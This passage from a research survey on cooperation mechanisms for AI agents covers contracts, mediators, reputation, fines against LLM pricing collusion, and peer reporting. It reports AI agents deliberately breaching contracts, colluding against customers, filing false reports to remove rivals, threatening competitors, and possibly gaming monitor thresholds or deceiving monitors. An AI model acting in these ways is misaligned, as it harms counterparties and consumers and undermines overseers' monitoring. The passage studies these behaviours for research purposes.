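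The scores are stricter in some games than in others. In the trust game, the pair earns 20 points if the first player invests and 8 if it doesn't, whether or not the second player shares. The score therefore measures only how often the first player invests, and a pair counts as fully cooperative even if the second player keeps everything. In the traveler's dilemma, the pair's average payoff equals the lower of the two prices, so the score is zero if either seller names 2. Some of the difference between these two columns comes from the scale rather than the models.

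The ranking changes completely in a stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Full cooperation earned 5 points, and agents averaged 4.96 with simple reputation records, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediators and 4.33 with contracts, compared with 3.67 without any mechanism. A stag hunt requires confidence in a partner, which a short record can provide. Contracts add proposals, votes and payments that the problem doesn't need, and GPT-4o and Qwen performed poorly with the extra complexity.

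In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that the comparison covers particular versions of each mechanism, and that others might rank differently. Tewolde suggests the ranking may arise because a contract states exactly how the incentives have changed and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate, while reputation requires an agent to interpret a history, predict what it means and work out a response.

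### Why fuller records did not help

Many of the records showed defection from the start. In the first round with reputation, before any histories existed, every model except the two Gemini versions defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

The models' responses to those records probably spread defection. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. As with image scoring in the Donor Game, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own record, so its next partner may punish it too. Fuller records could prevent this by showing which agent defected first. But under reputation, the models never cited reciprocity in their stated reasons, while they cited uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of them. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than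 with one that had no history.

Results from longer games also suggest that what a history contains matters more than its length. In *The Memory Curse*, where agents kept the same partners, showing them more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. The researchers then replaced the real history with invented records of cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, and cooperation largely recovered. More history seems to reduce cooperation when it gives agents more defections to react to.

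The evidence that fuller records are worse than simple ones is weaker than the averages suggest. When Tewolde and colleagues shortened the history in the prisoner's dilemma from three rounds to two, cooperation rose from 41 to 49 per cent with simple records and from 36 to 54 per cent with fuller ones, so fuller records then produced more cooperation. Lowering the chance of another round from 0.8 to 0.7 also increased cooperation under both kinds of record, although it should have reduced it by making a good reputation less valuable. With so few repeats, some of this may be noise, but the agents don't seem to have been weighing future rewards.

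Agents may do better with reputation if they have help interpreting it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, donations rose sharply when recipients could post messages about donors. Such messages can pass on a judgement, whereas CoopEval's agents had to form their own from a list of moves. Tewolde suggests that CoopEval's agents also had no way to agree on a norm for reading the records. An obvious next test is to build such a norm into the system, for example by labelling agents as in good or bad standing.

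### How agents chose a mediator or contract

CoopEval's agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and then every agent voted for as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A mediator proposal listed the action the mediator would play for each possible number of players delegating to it. A contract proposal listed a payment for each action. The player taking the action either paid that amount to the other players, who split it equally, or received it from them in equal shares. The winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

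Most proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Of the proposed contracts, 94 per cent in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma ensured that no agent could gain by defecting, whatever the others did. Contracts were harder to design for the trust game, probably because a contract has to set one payment per action even though the two players face different incentives. Claude's contracts succeeded in that game 83 per cent of the time, and other models' contracts succeeded 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

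Voting filtered out many of the bad designs. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and players then signed the winning contract more reliably still. A group therefore needs only one competent designer if the others can recognise a good proposal. This was easier with contracts than with mediators, because GPT-4o and Qwen often voted on a mediator and then failed to delegate to it.

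### What happened under selection

Tewolde and colleagues next asked what would happen if users switched to the models that earned most. They used replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which a strategy's share of the population grows if it does better than average. All six models start with equal shares, and at each of 1,000 steps

new share ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × average payoff)

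where the average payoff is what the model earns against the current population. In the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, for example, GPT-4o initially averaged 0.72 points and Claude 1.28. At that gap, GPT-4o's share falls about 5 per cent relative to Claude's at each step, so there would be hardly any GPT-4o agents left after 100 steps.

Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average score from 7 to 2 per cent. GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated regularly, and it lost points to partners that defected. With a mechanism, selection raised the score, to 99 per cent under repetition and practically 100 per cent under mediators and contracts. The models that cooperated reliably now scored highest, particularly when they met one another, while those that lost points through mistakes became rarer. Under mediators, for instance, GPT-4o began with only 24 per cent of the possible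 gain, compared with about 86 per cent for Claude and both versions of Gemini. As low-scoring models disappeared, the rest more often met partners that cooperated.

A model could also lose an early advantage. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff in the original population but the second-lowest at the end, because selection removed the models it had been earning well from.

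These results are encouraging, but selection was only among six existing models, whose payoffs against each other were already known. No model changed its strategy, and no new one entered to exploit the cooperators. In Axelrod's norms game, agents also established cooperation quickly, but mutation undid it over many generations. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't apply the method to reputation, because agents changed partners every round, which left no table of payoffs for each pairing.

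### Contracts between reinforcement learning agents

Contracts had already worked well for agents that learn by trial and error. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one agent proposed a contract before the game, and any other agent could veto it. The contract could include a payment on signing and payments that depended on the agents' actions and the state of the environment.

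They proved that every equilibrium of the game with contracts produces the highest possible total payoff, which is a stronger theorem than CoopEval's. The proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the others accept if it leaves them no worse off than having no contract. The proposer can therefore keep everything above that level, which gives it a reason to make the total as large as possible. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 1 point without a contract, and the pair gets 4 if both cooperate. The proposer could offer a contract that punishes defection and charges the other agent 1 point to sign. The proposer would then end up with 3 points and the other agent with 1, the same as the other agent would have had without a contract.

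The theorem needs strong assumptions. Every agent must see the full state of the game. Contracts must be able to attach a payment to any action in any state, and the payments must be large enough to outweigh any gain from deviating. Only one agent may propose, because Christoffersen and colleagues found an example with two proposers in which the first steers the game to improve its position in the second negotiation. The proof also assumes that agents accept contracts that benefit them. With three or more agents, one that expects another to veto loses nothing by vetoing as well, so universal rejection is an equilibrium here too, unless agents vote as though their own vote were decisive.

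Their experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a river is clean, but agents earn points only by eating apples. Under the contract, the others gave an agent points for each piece of waste it removed. In another game, cars approaching a merge held up an ambulance. The ambulance lost 100 points for each step of delay, while each car lost 1. Without transfers, no outcome would suit everybody, because the cars lose points by waiting. But the ambulance saves enough by going first to compensate them and still benefit.

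Agents with contracts got far more total reward than agents trained separately in nearly all of these games, and more than agents that could only give each other rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they reached the best possible total at every group size. Separate training did best with two agents in Harvest, a game about overusing a shared stock of apples, because there was enough for both and little conflict to resolve. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, agents with contracts struggled under ordinary training because they had to learn a contract's value while also learning how to behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by splitting training into two stages. Agents spent the first nine-tenths of training learning how to respond to random contracts. They then kept that behavior fixed while learning which contracts to propose and accept.

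The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, including which behaviour to reward, so the agents chose only a single number, such as the payment per piece of waste. CoopEval's language models did more of the design themselves, but in games with only two or four possible actions.

### Who enforces the payments

In both studies, the program that runs the game also makes the payments, so nobody can break a contract. Real agreements need someone to observe what happened and collect the money. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a payment of 2 works only if the enforcer collects it more than half the time, for the same reason that a fine has to be larger when detection is uncertain.

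Without enforcement, more recent models often break their contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash as customers and suppliers in a simulated catering business. Payments and deliveries alternated over 11 weeks. In one set of tests, each model carried out 180 prepared contracts with a program that honoured each contract until the model broke it. The models did so in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. It typically received all the goods and then withheld the final payment, when the supplier could no longer retaliate. This earned it about 6 per cent more than a program that honoured the contract.

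Difficulty doesn't explain most of these breaches, which were about as common under contracts that were easy to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 per cent for suppliers, who had to cope with spoilage and changing prices.

When the researchers told agents not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 3 and 13 per cent, but the agents also earned less. A company whose agent profits by breaking contracts may not want to add such an instruction, so Sajja and colleagues conclude that agents will need real institutional incentives to keep their contracts, which could come from repeated dealings, reputations or third-party enforcement.

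Software can enforce a contract written as code, but only for events it can observe. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with using a language model as a judge. Two agents crossed a board, using up a coloured chip for each square, and each started without chips of the other's colour. In one version, software automatically transferred chips according to the agreed terms. In another, the judge read the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. A judge can handle informal promises, but the outcome then depends on how it interprets them. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. They used the same judge model throughout, and the agents could deceive it only through what they said while negotiating.

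### Unequal contracts

A contract can raise the group's total while giving all of the gain to one side. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the proposer takes the whole gain. They suggest preventing this by limiting the size of payments, although that may rule out some of the best outcomes. In CoopEval, no player has the sole right to propose a contract, because players vote, and each contract must set the same payments for everybody. Even so, Gemini without reasoning earned 114 per cent of the full-cooperation gain under contracts, averaged over the four games, while Claude earned 56 per cent and GPT-4o 45 per cent. Contracts only transfer points between players, so Gemini's excess came from the others. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed or signed anything, though its results varied widely. Tewolde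 and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

Bargaining power also matters. Wyse and colleagues included boards on which one agent could reach the goal alone while the other needed its help, and the models did poorly on these. In principle, payments should help, because a chip is worth 5 points to an agent that doesn't need it and reaching the goal is worth at least 20 to one that does, so any price in between benefits both. But an agent that can reach the goal without a deal can hold out for most of the difference.

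Agents also sign contracts that harm them. About 15 per cent of the contracts that Sajja and colleagues' models negotiated left at least one side worse off, in expectation, than no deal. This was most common when prices and deliveries were highly uncertain. Unless the researchers prompted them, the models didn't add clauses about what should happen if something went wrong.

### The goal in the prompt, and newer models

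CoopEval's prompts give each agent the objective "to maximize your total points". The near-universal defection without a mechanism therefore shows mainly that the models can follow this instruction, and Anagnou and Salge's objection to supplied goals applies. The instruction suits Tewolde and colleagues' question of whether rules can make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own results. The agents' most common reasons for cooperating were self-interest and the search for an equilibrium, so their cooperation should last only as long as the mechanism does, like that of Baumann's agents in the prisoner's dilemma.

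Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with the newest models, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) repeated the one-off prisoner's dilemma with eight newer or cheaper models, including Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All eight defected essentially every time. GPT-4o was again the exception.

They also tested a fifth mechanism, which tells each agent how similar its partner is. If the partner is likely to make the same choice, an agent that cooperates may expect the partner to cooperate too. Suppose both currently defect, and the partner would match a switch to cooperation with probability b. Switching then earns 2b on average, compared with 1 for continuing to defect, so switching is better when b is above one half. This reasoning treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the partner's, which many decision theorists reject when neither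 choice causes the other. Six of the eight models followed this pattern, always defecting at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperating by 60 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from the models' answers to moral dilemmas or personality tests, agents achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain. They rank this second among the mechanisms, just above mediators, but they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In CoopEval's own prisoner's dilemma, repetition reached 77 per cent, and mediators and contracts did better. A dishonest agent might also be able to exploit similarity scores just by claiming a high one, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to a high score even when the prompt said it came from comparing random coin tosses.

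## Fines and suspensions against collusion in a simulated market

When the agents are competing firms, cooperation among them is usually collusion, because they gain at their customers' expense. Firms that want to collude face a social dilemma, since all of them earn more if all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the rest. They can solve it as other groups do, by punishing members that defect. To protect customers, a designer has to make this cooperation fail, and can use fines to do so.

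### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs can learn to collude without communicating or being instructed to. In their main experiment, two programs repeatedly set prices for similar products that each cost 1 to make. In a single-round equilibrium, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

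The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every possible price in every situation. A situation here is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

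α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, which was 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The next situation includes the price the program has just charged, so the table can come to reflect that a price cut today means lower profits tomorrow.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0 per cent (competition) to 100 per cent (monopoly). Once the programs' behaviour had stabilised, their profits averaged between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

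High prices don't prove collusion, since a program that has learned badly might also overcharge. So Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program then cut its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Both gradually returned to the old price, usually within five to seven rounds. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory can't punish, and they earned only slightly more than they would have under competition.

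The programs never punished permanently. While learning, each sometimes cut its price as an experiment, so permanent punishment would have trapped both at low prices. Collusion was weaker with more firms, at 64 per cent of the scale with three and 56 per cent with four. The programs also took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, which limits the practical threat from programs of this kind.

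Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level in a similar market. Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the prompt told agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability than when it said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They also rewound finished simulations and added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes. The agent then charged more, so fear of retaliation was probably one cause of the high prices.

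### Language model firms that divide a market

Firms can also collude by each leaving part of the market to the other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two firms that each decide how much to make of two goods, A and B. A firm can make up to 100 units in total. The market sets the price of each good:

price = 100 − (total units of that good) / 2

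In the main setup, the first firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the second firm's costs are the reverse. The table shows what follows from these numbers in a single round.

| | Price of A | Price of B | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 63.3 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 1,444 |
| Each firm makes only its cheaper good | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
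| The first firm starts making B again | 70 | 60 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. If the firms divide the market, each giving up one good, each earns 356 more per round. Either firm could then gain another 200 by returning to the good it gave up, which would cost its rival 600, so the division lasts only if something deters both from returning.

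Lin and colleagues ran pairs of identical models as firms for 50 rounds, without telling them when the game would end. The firms couldn't communicate, but each kept notes from round to round. In one run with GPT-4.1, each good ended up with a single seller, and consumers got about 73 per cent of the benefit they would have had under competition. Lin and colleagues report that firms did not return to a market once they had left it, and infer that the firms expected retaliation. Some of the firms' notes support this, including one firm's reminder to watch for "sudden retaliation" from its competitor.

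The prompt may have encouraged the division, however, by telling firms that making very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if this was more profitable. Lin and colleagues also didn't force a firm back into its old market to see how the other would respond, whereas Calvano and colleagues ran this kind of test with price cuts. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that such a test is essential because collusion depends on how agents would react to a defection, which prices alone don't show.

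### A published ladder of penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used Lin and colleagues' market to compare a written ban with enforced penalties. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition:

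- **No rules.** The prompt tells each firm to maximise its long-run profit.
- **Written ban.** The prompt also prohibits coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It says that firms may be monitored, but nothing happens to a firm that disobeys.
- **Enforcement.** A program monitors the market and penalises firms, and each firm's prompt includes a notice about its current status.

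The monitoring program uses fixed formulas, with no language model involved, and looks only at public data. It checks for four signals:

- Firms change their output sharply in the same direction at the same time.
- The firms' outputs of a good stay unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominates the market for a good. The program measures this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms split a market evenly and 1 when there is a single seller.
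- A firm concentrates its production on one good.

When the program finds enough evidence of collusion, it moves the firm up a scale of penalties. A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of improved behaviour earn a credit that lowers the firm's fine by one level. The researchers call the set of states and permitted moves between them a governance graph. They publish the graph before the run starts, and the program can make only the moves listed in it. A permanent log records every action.

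The fines are large enough to deter a firm if it expects to be caught often. A 35 per cent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so by the deterrence condition the fine outweighs the gain of 356 if the program imposes it in more than 56 per cent of rounds. At 100 per cent, a fine in about one round out of five is enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium. If costs matched those in Lin and colleagues' main setup, a firm would put about 64 per cent of its output into one good under competition. A run would then count as strong collusion if either firm exceeded about 74 per cent, and as severe if either exceeded about 84 per cent. High concentration can also put a run in these categories.

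| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Firms' combined profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The ban lowered Grok-4 Fast's average from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

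The escalating penalties worked more like continuous policing than like a deterrent. The program sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The first sanction typically took effect around round five. Nearly a quarter of the runs still ended with strong or severe collusion.

Mixed pairs of models colluded about as much as identical ones. Keppo, Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that other differences between firms matter more. In their pricing game, two patient agents built on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22 per cent above the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to data on its competitor. It was still 21 per cent when one agent ran on a smaller model. With five patient agents, it was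 only 3 per cent. Limiting data sharing or attracting more competitors might therefore reduce collusion without fines.

### Did the fines reduce collusion?

The experiment gives good evidence that monitoring, notices and penalties together made firms specialise less. It is weaker evidence that customers benefited, because the program penalises firms for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers use the same two measures to score collusion. They report profits but not prices or consumer benefits. Profits fell by 16 per cent, but some of that was the fines themselves.

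Specialisation can be a poor guide to harm in this market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that firms in Lin and colleagues' study frequently settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If the two firms do this with opposite goods, both goods sell for 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,438, slightly less than under competition. The scoring system would still class this as severe collusion. Customers can benefit when firms specialise in what they make most cheaply, as long as the firms make enough of it. Lin and colleagues, who did measure consumer benefits, found that many models divided the market but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

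The notices may also have worked as instructions. In every round, penalised firms received the instruction to "Diversify across commodities", which the scoring rewards. The written ban prohibited specialisation but then included an instruction to choose the quantities that maximised the firm's own profit. So the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as in whether they imposed penalties. The researchers also chose the fine schedule after trying several versions in the same market, while the ban was a single fixed text. To isolate the effect of the fines, they would need to test the notices without fines and the fines without notices.

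*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) did separate the two, in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, prices ended up 57 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A warning that the market was monitored reduced this to 24 per cent. When a regulator instead deducted damages from the agents' profits without telling them, it fell to 8 per cent. The agents' notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Penalties can therefore work without instructions, though Garra ran only seven simulations per condition. The regulator also knew the competitive price, which a real one would have to estimate.

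Garra's penalties rose with the amount of overcharging, following a model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel settles on, while a fixed fine does not change that price. The fines in the governance graph have a similar problem to fixed fines because they take a percentage of the firm's whole profit. The output that maximises profit also maximises 65 per cent of profit, so a firm that expects a fine has no reason to collude a little less. Its only incentive is to avoid triggering the fine or to earn back its good standing.

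Firms might therefore learn to stay just below the thresholds. To get relief from penalties, they need a concentration index of 0.65 or less. Two firms could each hold about 77 per cent of the market for a different good and still pass that test, although the scoring system would class this as strong collusion and the separate check on specialisation might catch it. Firms might also divide the market until they get a warning, stop until it expires and then start again. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could exploit thresholds and penalty-free cycles like this, but they didn't test agents that were trying to. Their notices list what the program monitors but not the thresholds, so a firm would have to find these by trial and error or read the published rules.

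Suspending one firm in a two-firm market has a more basic drawback, because it leaves the other as the only seller of both goods. The program rejected 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough, and these rejections probably spared customers some of the harm of having a single seller.

Other studies suggest that neither bans nor fines work consistently. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in a pricing game. When the prompt told agents to avoid collusion, the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, yet the firms earned less. The agents seem to have become worse at pricing, which hurt both firms and customers. A similar instruction worked better on GPT-5.4, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini also responded to one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore generalise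 too far when they state that prohibitions "do not bind under optimisation pressure".

Fines had little effect on the small DeepSeek model. A second copy of the model acted as a warden and decided how much to fine the firms. Their extra profit fell only from 44 to 39 per cent of the monopoly level, a difference well within the margin of error. One possible reason is that agents learn more easily from a fixed schedule of penalties than from another language model's judgements.

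### Institutions or better training

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues intended their experiment as a test of a broader proposal. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same short title, argue that safety can't rest only on how developers train each model. They give three reasons:

- A model may learn goals during training that differ from the ones its developers intended.
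- A capable model may treat its safety training as optional when that training gets in the way of a goal.
- Agents that each behave well alone may still reach harmful outcomes together, as colluding firms do.

They propose building institutions around the agents, with monitoring, rewards and penalties that make compliance each agent's best option. They present this as a supplement to training.

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make a similar case about agents that share limited resources such as computing power, databases and code. They want researchers to evaluate a model together with the institution it operates in, because the same model may behave differently under different rules. They want sanctions that agents can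 understand and that are legitimate, proportionate and reversible, not simply more punishment. The governance graph meets some of these requirements, since it starts with a warning and lets firms recover. But its fines depend on a firm's profit and record, not on how much harm the firm has done. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also think people should have a say in which values these institutions promote, even if AI systems eventually run them.

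Pierucci and colleagues' third reason is the most convincing, and collusion illustrates it well. Each firm in Lin and colleagues' market followed its prompt to maximise profit. Testing one firm alone would not have revealed the collusion.

The first two reasons Pierucci and colleagues give also make their own solution harder. If training has given a model hidden goals, the designer doesn't know which penalties would matter to it. They also worry that models can recognise tests and deceive evaluators, and such a model might deceive an institution's monitors too. The market experiment avoids this difficulty because the prompts tell firms to maximise profit and the program takes profit away. It shows that institutions can influence agents whose goals are known, but the case for institutions is supposed to be strongest when agents' goals are unknown.

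Changing the model can work better than changing the rules. In the experiment with the small DeepSeek model, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with collusion and steered the model away from that pattern as it reasoned. Extra profit fell to about 1 per cent of the monopoly level, far lower than under the warden's fines. The method also worked with three firms, with different price scales and on models from another family. The researchers treat this as early evidence that developers can steer models towards competition. They want models to be certified before firms can use them to make market decisions, because agents that reason can collude without leaving evidence of intent. The certification would have to test how models behave, because other language models rated the written reasoning as equally collusive whether the agents were competing or colluding.

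That method requires access to every firm's model, which a marketplace operator usually lacks. That limit is the best practical argument for institutions, but fines, like contracts, need an enforcer outside the simulation. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover firms whose agents collude without communicating. A fine would also fall on the company, and its agent would respond only if the company included the loss in the agent's data or changed its instructions.

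Institutions also depend on good information. The governance graph can rely on a simple program because the simulation publishes exactly how much each firm produces. Without such data, the enforcer may have to rely on agents' reports about each other, some of which may be false.

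## Peer reporting when some agents file false reports

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests an enforcer that must rely on agents' reports about each other. Any agent can report another for breaking the platform's norms. The platform may then remove the reported agent, which earns nothing for the rest of the game. Reporting is free, so agents have less reason to leave it to others than they do with costly punishment. But when agents are competing, one may profit from a rival's removal even if the rival broke no norm.

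### Three competitions and two kinds of bad agent

Each game lasts 15 rounds. The prompts list the norms, tell the agents to report violations, and warn that a reported agent may be banned.

- **Marketing.** Each of 16, 32 or 64 agents posts one advert a round for its own product. Each of 64 simulated users votes for a favourite post or abstains, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules, which forbid deceptive claims, for example.
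- **Chatbots.** The program pairs up 16, 32 or 64 agents at random each round. Both agents in a pair answer the same request, and the one that more of five simulated users prefer gets 1 point. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies.
- **Fishery.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds 3,000 fish, in a game adapted from GovSim. Each can catch up to 100 fish a round. The norms call for sustainable fishing and honesty about catches.

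Half the agents in each game are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents using three different prompts. The first tells agents to win at all costs. The second adds a hint that the enforcement system could help them get rid of competitors, and the third explicitly tells them to use reports for this.

They created the other bad agents by fine-tuning a model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, all unrelated to the games. This method uses emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that it can also arise without any deliberately bad data, when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. An agent like this could therefore end up on a platform even if nobody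 meant to build one.

A model with emergent misalignment may behave badly in one situation and well in another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could help predict how misaligned it would be on that question afterwards.

For comparison, Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned the good agents on good advice and secure code. Both groups had the same amount of extra training, so any difference between them should come from the content of the examples.

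### False reports from agents never trained to file them

The simplest rule removes every agent that anyone reports. Under this rule, the fine-tuned bad agents broke norms far more often than the good ones in all three games, even though their prompts told them to follow the norms. In the marketing and chatbot games, most of the bad agents' reports were false, and the rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, and the rule worked more or less as intended.

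Nobody had trained these agents to abuse a reporting system. They sometimes stated their motive in their written reasoning. One marketing agent, for example, reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Bad agents linked reports to competition far more often than good ones did. In rare cases they also used private messages to ask other agents to file reports, or to threaten competitors.

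The result doesn't seem to depend on one model, since agents built on GPT-OSS-120B behaved similarly. Doubling the bad examples from 10,000 to 20,000 led to more false reports, while doubling the good examples led to more accurate ones.

In the marketing and chatbot games, agents prompted only to win at all costs filed somewhat more false reports than good agents did. Prompted agents approached the level of the fine-tuned agents only when the prompt hinted at abuse. In the fishery, the prompted agents filed false reports far more often than the fine-tuned agents did, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds. The win-at-all-costs prompt doesn't mention reporting, but it says that the other agents "will be eliminated", which may have led the prompted agents to file false reports.

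### Why the fishery was different

Ye and Steinhardt think the fine-tuned agents were acting strategically. In the marketing game, agents compete for a fixed number of votes. With 16 agents and every user voting, each agent gets four votes on average. Removing any one agent, honest or not, raises the average for the rest to 4.27.

In the fishery, it matters much more whom an agent reports. The fish regrow by the same formula as in Gupta and colleagues' lake, so 20 agents can catch at most 225 fish a round, or about 11.3 each, without shrinking the stock. If one agent takes 100, the other 19 can sustainably take only 6.6 each. Removing that agent raises their share by 5.3, to 11.8. Removing an agent that kept to its fair share would raise it by only 0.6. An accurate report therefore benefits the remaining agents about nine times as much as a false one.

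This explanation works less well for the chatbots. An agent can expect to win about half its matches against average opponents, however many there are, so removing one improves its leaderboard rank but not its reward. The prompt may have contributed to the false reports. In early trials, agents rarely reported even obvious violations, so Ye and Steinhardt added a note to the prompt in which they asked agents to think about how to improve their standing and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Good agents got the same note, so it can't explain why the bad ones lied more. But agents already inclined to cheat may have taken it as a hint that reports were a way to win.

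Violations are also easier to spot in the fishery, where every agent sees what the others caught. Marketing agents see only the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts. Their reports were also less likely to be right by chance, because fewer of them committed violations. In a sample of transcripts, the researchers' automated judge found violations by 31 per cent of the marketing agents and 55 per cent of the fishers. Violation rates can't be the whole explanation, though, because the figure for chatbots was 56 per cent.

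The number of competitors had no clear effect on how often agents filed false reports. In the marketing game, removing one rival gains each remaining agent about 0.27 votes when there are 16 agents, but less than 0.02 when there are 64. Ye and Steinhardt suggest either that false reports are worthwhile whenever an agent can file them, or that current models don't adjust their strategy to the amount of competition. The second explanation seems more likely. Under the simplest rule, an agent loses nothing by filing a report, so a fully calculating agent would report every rival in the first round, but the fine-tuned agents didn't do this.

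### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest rule, which they call Naive, with four others. One of these, Checked, adds a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a checker. The checker reads the reporter's stated reason and the reported agent's actions in the last three rounds, and the platform removes the agent only if the checker finds a clear violation. The researchers chose a small model because checking every report with a large one would be expensive, but the cost still rises with the number of reports. An agent whose report is rejected can also file another in the next round.

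Backfire removes the reporter if the checker rejects its report. This stops agents from flooding the platform with false reports, but it treats an honest mistake like a deliberate lie. It also puts honest reporters at risk. Suppose an agent files one accurate report every round and the checker wrongly rejects one in ten. The agent's chance of surviving all 15 rounds is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent. An agent that understood this would leave the reporting to others, so second-order free riding would return.

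RepVote gives more weight to agents with a good record of reporting. If the checker has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the agent's reliability is

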